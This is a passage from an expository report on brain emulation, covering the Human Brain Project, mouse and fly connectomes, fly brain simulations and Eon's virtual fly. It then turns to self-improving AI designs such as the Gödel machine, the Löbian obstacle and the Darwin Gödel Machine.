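In November 2009, a few months after Markram's TED talk, a team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, and ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. In a letter to IBM, his former partner in Blue Brain, Markram objected that the simulated neurons were points, with no branches or detailed ion channels, and that the simulation was nowhere near a cat's brain.

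IBM's model had about 50,000 times as many neurons as the 2015 rat circuit, but each one was far simpler. Neuron count is therefore a better measure of the computer's capacity than of the model's likeness to a brain. A programmer can raise the count by copying the same simple unit, without learning anything new about the brain.

Markram was right about the comparison with a cat, but using point neurons would not by itself rule out a minimal brain emulation. The wiring was at least as serious a problem, because IBM's team based it on typical patterns of connection in the cortex rather than on the brain of an actual cat. Markram's rat circuit, though detailed, did not reproduce the wiring of an actual rat's brain either.

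### The open letter and the change of aims

Within a year, the Human Brain Project faced public opposition from neuroscientists. In spring 2014 its leaders planned to drop a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, along with its 18 laboratories. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists responded with an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which called the project's approach "overly narrow" and questioned both its science and its management. They said they would not apply for the partnering projects, which were supposed to bring in about half the budget, unless the Commission acted on their recommendations. The letter eventually gathered more than 800 signatures.

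In September 2014, Frégnac and Laurent, who had signed the open letter criticizing the Human Brain Project, set out the scientific case against it. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless it is constrained by data and tests precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed connectome to constrain its simulation and had stated no biological hypotheses to test. They feared that it would build a massive database and feed it into simulations without experiments to correct the mistakes.

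Supporters replied that biologists had also criticized the Human Genome Project at first and had been proved wrong. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals. Their argument seems better, because biologists could check how much of the genome they had read, while there was no agreed way to tell when a simulated human brain was finished or whether it was right.

The project's members said the letter had "saddened" them and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. In October 2014 the board of directors launched a mediation process led by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. All but two of the mediation committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point, Scientific American reported.

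The committee published its findings in March 2015. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), it criticized the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, particularly Markram, and wanted the project to break its planned simulation into smaller parts. It also found money problems. Research Professional News lists reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and the reluctance of national agencies to become partners.

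The Commission's own reviewers were less critical of the work and saw decent progress in some subprojects. They were no less critical of the publicity, and told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", as quoted in Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. The board took over the duties of Markram and the two other executive directors. In slides for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) listed its remedies, including less concentrated power and a larger role for cognitive neuroscience.

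After that, the project focused more on shared tools for neuroscientists. It ended in September 2023 without a working simulation of a whole human brain. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online service that offers brain atlases, data and simulation software. Blue Brain closed in December 2024, and a new organization, the Open Brain Institute, now offers access to its models and software.

Both projects produced tools and data that other researchers can use. Markram and colleagues put their recordings, neuron models and predicted connections online, and extended a widely used simulator, NEURON, to run large circuits on supercomputers. While building the rat circuit, the team also found that published estimates of 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre were too low to account for the number of synapses, so they counted again and found about 109,000. Even Frégnac and Laurent thought that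 the Human Brain Project had spurred the United States and China to start well-funded brain programmes of their own. A project that had promised only tools and data might have caused much less anger.

### Mapping mammalian wiring

While the Human Brain Project was changing course, other groups were measuring the brain's wiring directly. The MICrONS consortium in the United States has mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex with electron microscopes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons for errors. Before scanning the tissue, the consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal for around two hours. It therefore has both the wiring and the activity of the same piece of brain, which Blue Brain lacked.

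The whole dataset cost about $100 million, according to Schons, and covers 0.2% of a mouse brain. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. The largest comparable human map is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked only 104 neurons by September 2025.

The amount of data is a problem in itself. To follow the thinnest nerve fibres, a microscope has to record a point about every 10 nanometres in each direction, or 10¹⁵ points per cubic millimetre. At two bytes per point, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would need 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte, which matches the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give. They estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Schons puts humanity's total storage capacity in 2025 at tens to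 hundreds of zettabytes. Recent compression methods have shrunk brain images of this kind by a factor of up to 128.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Raw images of the whole brain | About 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes |
| Connectome at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Connectome at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Most neurons recorded at once, one by one | About 1 million | Hundreds to about 1,000 |

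The costs in the table are the price per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons. Researchers recently paid $100 per neuron for larval zebrafish. For mice the price is still often $1,000 or more, and at that rate a whole mouse connectome would cost at least $70 billion. Most of the money goes on proofreading, because tracing software sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and a person can take more than 40 hours to correct a complex mouse neuron.

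Schons calculates from a recent Google paper that better tracing software makes proofreading about 84 times faster than a 2023 estimate assumed. If proofreading becomes a minor expense, he expects each mouse connectome to cost $30–90 million, after an initial $150–250 million for equipment and buildings. These are projections for a project nobody has carried out, but a mouse connectome now looks like a matter of funding and engineering. A human connectome would still be enormously expensive, even at a dollar per neuron.

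Recording activity is harder to scale up than scanning structure. Researchers can take years to scan a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, through tissue that scatters light or with electrodes that damage it. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1–2% of the brain, and are usually too slow to detect individual spikes. Schons expects that, at the current rate of progress, recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron will not be possible until late this century, if ever.

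Researchers may therefore have to work out what neurons do from how they look. There is some evidence that this can work. In a 2021 study that Schons describes, Holler and colleagues measured synapses in mouse cortex electrically, then examined them under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size predicted its strength. The proposal is to train software on many small pieces of brain whose activity and structure are both known, then apply it to the rest. Schons admits that this is speculative and might fail entirely.

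Like Blue Brain, this approach uses rules to fill in what nobody has measured. But Blue Brain had to guess which neurons were connected, while researchers with a real connectome would have to guess only the strengths of the connections and other properties. Their models would also preserve the differences in wiring between individual mice instead of averaging them out.

### The largest simulations so far

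Computers have advanced faster than data about the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would need 1–2 terabytes of memory. A leading chip in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them would have enough. Moving signals between chips is harder than providing the memory, and it becomes a severe problem at the scale of a human brain.

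In the largest human-scale attempt that Schons describes, Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, 120 times slower than real time. The team used a scan of Feng's own brain to guide the density of neurons and the connections between regions, so the simulation is in a loose sense a model of one person.

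The likeness is very coarse. A brain scan of this kind cannot show individual synapses, so the team had to assume nearly all the fine wiring. To test the model, they converted its spikes into the blood-oxygen signal that a scanner would measure, compared this with real scans of Feng, and found a moderate correlation. But each point in such a scan averages tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more, and many different circuits could produce the same average. The simulation is remarkable engineering, but like IBM's in 2009, it mainly shows what the hardware can do.

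Mouse simulations have fewer neurons and more biological detail. In November 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons, each with branches and ion channels, and 26 billion synapses. This is close to what Blue Brain set out to do, and it has nearly 300 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2015 circuit. But no one has mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex, so this team also had to estimate the individual connections.

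The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain was probably a few decades away. It reported estimates of three to eight years for a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a project on an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than the Human Brain Project's core funding. They want researchers to use such animals to learn which biological details matter before anyone tries to emulate a mammal.

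## The fruit fly brain: from images in 2018 to working models in 2026

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as a worm's whole nervous system and about a five-hundredth as many as a mouse's brain. Flies navigate, court and form long-term memories, so copying a fly's brain would be a much larger achievement than copying a worm's. Researchers can also test a model's predictions in living flies by using optogenetics to switch a chosen type of neuron on or off.

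### From images to a connectome

At the end of the 2010s, researchers had pictures of a whole adult fly brain but no complete wiring diagram. For *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018), Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues cut one female's brain into 7,062 slices about 40 nanometres thick and photographed all but 12 of them. They built faster cameras and a robot to change the samples. The result was about 21 million images, or 106 terabytes, which counted as a complete scan on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder.

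Zheng and colleagues traced neurons from slice to slice only in selected circuits, mainly those that carry smell signals to the mushroom body, a brain region flies use to learn about odours. This showed that the images were good enough for tracing neurons.

The first large map came from a different fly. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) covered about 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. Software did the first tracing, and people then spent more than 50 person-years correcting it. The map left out gap junctions because the images were not sharp enough to show them.

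Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues built the full connectome from the 2018 images and described it in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). They realigned the images, traced every neuron with software, and put the results online, where fly laboratories, trained teams and volunteers corrected them. The finished map, known as FlyWire, has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses. It stops at the neck, so it lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Other groups have since mapped the brain and cord together in one female and one male.

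### A model built from synapse counts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the FlyWire map into a running model. It has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, although later descriptions often give about 140,000, the size of the finished map. Two equations govern each neuron:

τₘ dv/dt = V₀ − v + g

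τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. The voltage drifts back to rest over about 20 milliseconds (τₘ), and the input fades over about 5 milliseconds (τₛ). When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike raises g in each downstream neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

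With these values, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. A companion paper to the connectome, *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, counts around 15.1 million connections between neurons, so the average connection has fewer than four synapses. A neuron in the model therefore normally fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

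Shiu and colleagues based the signs on software that predicts a neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory. The model neurons were otherwise identical. The team did not train the model. They fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9's response to sugar was therefore partly built in, but the team did not choose which neurons would carry the signal.

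To test the feeding circuit, the team used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make MN9 fire when activated. The prediction was positive for 11 types. The team then activated the same 106 types with light in living flies. The flies extended the proboscis in response to 10 of those 11 types and to 4 of the 95 predicted to have no effect, which means 95% of the predictions were correct. Always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall accuracy.

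Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress MN9, but not when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had not used it to set the 0.275-millivolt value. When they activated the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons, activity spread to the neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal cleaning. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal. A person reading the wiring diagram would probably have expected both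 groups to activate the cell strongly.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were right, or 84% excluding the feeding screen. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were correct.

These results look much better than the poor predictions from the worm's connectome, but the questions were easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron responds at all, in two well-studied circuits, while the worm researchers had tried to predict the size of responses across the whole head. Shiu's team did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

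The model's mistakes also have recognizable causes. All its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. In real flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model did not predict this. Its prediction was also wrong for a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, signals that worm models also leave out.

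### Eon's fly and the claim of an upload

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off itself, walked on and began to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team had joined existing brain models to an existing body model.

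The program works in a loop. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

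The brain model's commands were simple. A neuron called oDN1 set the forward speed, the neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 controlled turning, another group started grooming, and MN9 started feeding. Separate controllers in the body model, trained earlier to imitate real flies, moved the six legs. Eon Systems compares the brain's signals to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, which in a real fly turns signals from more than 1,000 descending brain neurons into steps.

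The team also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how far a given firing rate turns the body, and Eon Systems calls these choices somewhat arbitrary. The simulated fly has only a few senses and behaviours, and it has no hunger, hormones or learning. A separate model of the visual system feeds activity into the brain, but Eon Systems calls this activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The company also says the results do not prove that brain structure alone can account for all of a fly's behaviour.

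Eon's public statements went much further. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Michael Andregg: "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, though nobody had mapped more than a small part of a mouse brain's wiring.

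Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the brain sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants tests of what happens inside the model, such as whether it has the internal compass that living flies use to keep track of direction.

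Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths, Techyes reports. This is not quite right, since Shiu's model includes rough estimates of both.

Eon's own technical post supports a far more modest claim than Andregg's. The video cannot show how much the fly's wiring contributed, because Eon reported no comparison with a scrambled connectome or with a very simple program, which could reach the food by turning towards the stronger taste. Random commands could make the body walk but would rarely take it to the food, so Carboncopies Foundation goes a little too far when it suggests that even random signals could produce similar behaviour. Like the Lego worm robot, the virtual fly was not a copy of an individual animal.

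### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team showed that lifelike movement can be misleading, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues gave a fly's body the nervous system of a worm.

The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the positions and movements of its parts. The team fed their signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, without regard to what those neurons normally detect. An artificial neural network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. They left the worm's own connections unchanged.

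The result walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. A worm has no legs, so its connectome cannot contain instructions for using them. The decoder had learned to turn whatever activity the worm's neurons produced into walking. Tuthill and his colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

One such case proves that realistic behaviour does not show that a brain model is right. An eLife reviewer of Tuthill's paper thought its main purpose was to counter Eon's claims. But the experiment does not show that Eon's brain model was meaningless. Eon connected its virtual senses and commands to neurons whose roles biologists had already studied, while the worm's sensory neurons received arbitrary signals. The experiment shows that a viewer cannot tell the two cases apart by watching a video.

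Training can hide errors even when the connectome comes from the right animal. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's connectome as the fixed wiring of a network and trained the rest of the network to control a fly's body. They trained a second network in the same way after randomly rewiring the connectome, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. It also learned to walk but steered less accurately. In the sharpest turns, its heading was off by 13.6 degrees on average, compared with 8.3 for the real wiring.

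The real wiring helped, but training compensated for much of the effect of incorrect wiring. Jin and colleagues' simulated fly also walked even though they treated glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu had assumed it was inhibitory. Good walking is therefore poor evidence that a trained model is biologically accurate.

### Testing an untrained connectome

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues modelled all 172,433 cells listed in a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training the network (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They kept Shiu's equations and values, including the 0.275 millivolts, and connected the network to a simulated body through fixed, handwritten rules. They released 20 virtual flies, which differed in their random inputs and starting conditions, into nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour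 sources.

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Real wiring, mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Randomly rewired | 18% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The rewired network is the most important comparison. Each neuron kept its sign and its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, but the team randomized which neurons it connected to. The body, the rules and the arenas stayed the same. If the body or the rules alone explained the original fly's success, as critics suspected of Eon's fly, the rewired fly should have done about as well. It did much worse, which shows that success depended on the specific wiring.

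A second control tested whether the flies were using their senses. The team recorded the commands sent to the legs during successful runs, then turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start and replayed the commands without any input from the brain. These flies reached 2% of an arena's sources on average, while flies that started from the same angle with their senses working reached 94%. The original flies had therefore not just followed a path that happened to pass the odours.

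But the 95% figure exaggerates how much of the navigation the brain model did. One of the hand-written rules compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The brain model supplies only one number, which sets how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards the odour or away. This number is the difference in activity between two groups of mushroom-body neurons, one that drives approach in real flies and one that drives avoidance. Minnick and colleagues scaled it using the intact network, where it averaged 1.41, and it fell to 0.11 in the rewired network.

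They then removed the mushroom body and fixed the number at about its normal value. In a test with three sources, the damaged flies went from finding none to finding all three, so a constant had replaced everything the mushroom body contributed to the task. The experiment shows that the real wiring carries odour signals to the right neurons in the right balance, which is an achievement for an untrained network. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the connectome computes which way to turn.

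Their tests outside the body depend less on such rules. They chose 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, such as the one from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, and set the criteria for success in advance. Activating the start of a pathway had to activate its target, rewiring had to remove at least half of the effect, and the result had to fit what the pathway does in living flies. Seven of the 15 passed. With so many neurons to look at, it would have been easy to find something that resembled a success if they had set the criteria afterwards.

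In the test of the escape response, a large neuron called the giant fibre failed to activate the motor neuron for jumping in the model. In a real fly, gap junctions also link these two cells, but the connectome does not show them. When the team added an artificial connection to stand in for them, the pathway worked.

In one of the tests the model passed, activating DNa02 on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. This met the criterion, but in the simulated body it turns the fly away from the activated side, while a real fly turns towards it. Real DNa02 neurons shorten the steps on their own side, and a silent model has no ongoing leg activity for them to reduce. When the team added weak background activity, the drive on that side fell as it should, but by slightly less than the threshold they had set.

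The model's sense of smell was less realistic. In real flies, 5–10% of the mushroom body's main neurons respond to an odour. In the model 68% did, and about as many kept firing after the odour had gone. This spoiled an experiment on learning, in which the team weakened certain synapses of active neurons whenever the simulated fly received a punishment signal. Trained flies avoided the odour, but so did flies that had received the signal with no odour present, so the training had not taught flies to connect the two. To limit avoidance to flies that had experienced both together, the team had to reduce one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength, an adjustment that did not come from the connectome.

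### Which criteria remain unmet

The fly models come close to the "minimal brain emulation" that Zanichelli and colleagues defined, but they do not meet every requirement.

| Requirement | Shiu and colleagues | Minnick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the brain's neurons | Yes, about 91% | Probably, since the model includes every neuron in the connection list |
| Accurate connectome | Mostly, for chemical synapses | Partly, because software missed many synapses |
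| Diverse cell types | No | No |
| At least point neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Yes |

The clearest gap in both models is cell types. FlyWire distinguishes more than 8,400 types of neuron, but the models' neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Missing synapses are a particular problem for Minnick's model. In the map it uses, a typical mushroom-body neuron has about 37 outgoing synaptic links, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly.

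Neither model would count as a faithful emulation even if these gaps were closed. Both leave out gap junctions and neuropeptides, and both are inactive without input, while a living fly's brain is always active. For the same reasons, neither reaches the third level of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a functional brain emulation. Neither team compared its model with recordings from most of a living fly's brain.

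Minnick and colleagues propose adding the missing features one at a time, starting with realistic background activity, mapped electrical synapses and different synaptic strengths for different transmitters. After each change, they can run the model through the same 15 pathway tests and nine arenas to see whether it has become more like a fly.

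## The Gödel machine: a design for self-improvement by proof

Unlike brain emulation, which starts from something that already works, a seed AI needs a design. The most exact one available in the 2010s was the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in mathematical detail in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

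### How the machine works

The machine has a lifetime of T steps. At each step it has an internal state s, which includes its software, and its environment has a state Env. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and produces outputs, such as commands to a robot.

The starting software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can use any existing method, such as reinforcement learning. The other, a proof searcher, looks for rewrites of the software by reasoning from axioms, which are statements that the designers supply and the machine treats as true.

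| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the machine's memory | The counter that marks the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions and computing | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11" |
| Environment | What the designers know about how the world reacts | The world follows one of a given set of probability rules |
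| Uncertainty | The ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability | How to calculate an expected value |
| Initial state | The starting contents of memory, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 start as "010" |
| Utility | The goal | Maximize expected future reward |

In the usual version, the utility at time t is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

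The proof searcher runs many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line and can propose a replacement for the machine's software. It can add a line only if the line is an axiom, follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or records something the machine has just read from its own memory. This prevents mistakes in the reasoning. The search succeeds when a proof ends with the "target theorem":

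u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here "do not switch" means retaining the present software, which would keep searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the change take time. If the machine can be ready by t₁, it transfers control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine would only have to prove that the time saved over its lifetime is worth more than the time needed to make the change, without calculating either utility exactly. It could also change its goal, but only if the change scored better under its present goal, which rules out the shortcut of adopting a trivially easy goal.

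### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the specific sense that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The theorem applies to any utility function that can be written formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. The result follows because the "do not switch" side of the target theorem already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. If waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false.

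Assuming that the axioms are consistent is not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose a robot's designers include an axiom that its motor never overheats. The robot might correctly prove from this that it should always run the motor at full power, and then destroy itself by doing so. The theorem guarantees good rewrites only if the designers described the machine and its environment correctly.

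The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass over some useful changes. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This reply is unconvincing because programmers regularly improve software by trying changes and keeping those that work. The theorem does not determine how large the gains will be either, so every rewrite could be an improvement while r, the ratio of each gain to the one before, stayed far below 1.

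Yampolskiy sets out the argument that a program's rewrites are part of what it could do from the start, and *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) formalizes it. A fixed program with the same outside resources could solve anything the self-rewriting machine can, though perhaps far more slowly.

### Why nobody built a useful one

The simplest obstacle is the time the search could take. If the shortest program that produces a suitable proof has 30 instructions, with 10 choices for each, there are 10³⁰ candidates of that length. A computer that tested a billion a second would need 10²¹ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹³ years, to try them all, which is more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

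Schmidhuber's searcher improves on one that lists every possible proof, because a short program can generate a long proof. He also showed that its running time has the best possible order, a measure that leaves out constant factors, however large. If a proof technique takes f steps, the searcher takes at most a constant multiple of f. That constant is 1 divided by the share of time the searcher gives to the technique, and in this example it is 10³⁰.

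Schmidhuber was aware of this problem. He criticized rival designs for constants far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and pointed out that a Gödel machine could in principle switch to a faster proof searcher once it had proved the change worthwhile. However, it would have to find the first such proof with the slow searcher. He ended the paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add at the start to make the search practical.

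Describing a real environment is at least as hard. Short proofs exist in toy worlds, such as one where the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever. In the real world, a weak assumption, such as that events follow some rule a computer could calculate, would support few useful conclusions, and stronger assumptions might be wrong. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI that writes code. The tool might help or confuse the AI, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms that settle the question.

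The machine also has to describe itself accurately while it runs. For example, reading the counter that marks the next instruction takes several instructions, which change the counter. Schmidhuber's design includes rules for deciding which parts of memory the machine can safely read.

Schmidhuber and his colleague Bas Steunebrink tried to turn the design into software, and in 2011 they presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. In MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said that automated reasoning was maturing enough for a machine to decide for itself when, where and how to change its code, but he described building an actual Gödel machine as "ongoing work".

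That December, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) said that the Gödel machine "remains to be implemented" and that it is extremely hard to prove that all later rewrites would stay beneficial under the original goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until powerful language models arrived. The systems built with those models dropped the requirement for proof.

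### The Löbian obstacle

Some difficulties would remain even with faster computers. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule but thinks much faster. The agent cannot work out each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could, it would have little need for the successor. It therefore needs a general proof that all of the successor's actions will be safe.

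The agent knows that the successor will act only on proofs from T. To complete the argument, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". That looks like a trivial step for an agent that relies on T itself. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 blocks it. For any statement φ, and any T that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

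So the agent can take the step only for statements that it can already prove. If it could take the step for every statement, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore has to check its successor's actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. Agents with limited memory face the same problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

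Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this "Löbian obstacle" in work announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). Their "tiling" agents approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent in this work trusts a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

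The obstacle does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem. He correctly argued that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that a change leads to, but such a proof may not exist. If the main benefit of the rewrite that doubles the searcher's speed is that later rewrites arrive sooner, the machine has to show that those later rewrites will be good. The only available evidence is that the new searcher will have proved them good, and Löb's theorem prevents the machine from relying on that in general.

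One partial answer is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉. But the hundredth successor has only T₀ and cannot approve another like itself, whereas a seed AI should be able to keep producing successors. Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, treats the subscript as an unspecified number, so that parent and successor can share the same rules.

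Too much trust causes a different problem. For example, an agent might have to press a button at some point but be allowed to leave the job to a successor. If it trusts any successor that reasons as it does, it can conclude that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, and do nothing. Each successor can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed attempts to avoid both failures in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They thought proof-based agents were the best formal model then available for studying how an agent reasons about a smarter successor, but doubted whether real agents would act only on proofs.

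That doubt may make the obstacle less important in practice. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

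### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine is also a program that rewrites itself, but it accepts changes based on test results rather than proofs. Schmidhuber had used a similar principle in the 1990s, in a learning program that undid changes to itself that had not led to faster rewards. The new system could propose far more ambitious changes because a large language model wrote them.

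It started with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds the system did the following:

1. It chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model read the records of the parent's failures and suggested one improvement.
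3. The parent made this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the copy on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

The system chose parents at random but favoured agents with high scores and few working offspring. An agent's weight in the draw rose steeply with its score and was divided by one more than its number of working offspring. With the team's settings, an agent that solved half the tasks but already had nine working offspring had about the same chance as one that solved a fifth and had none. This kept weak agents in use, in case their descendants did better. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a change lowered the score before later changes raised it to a new high.

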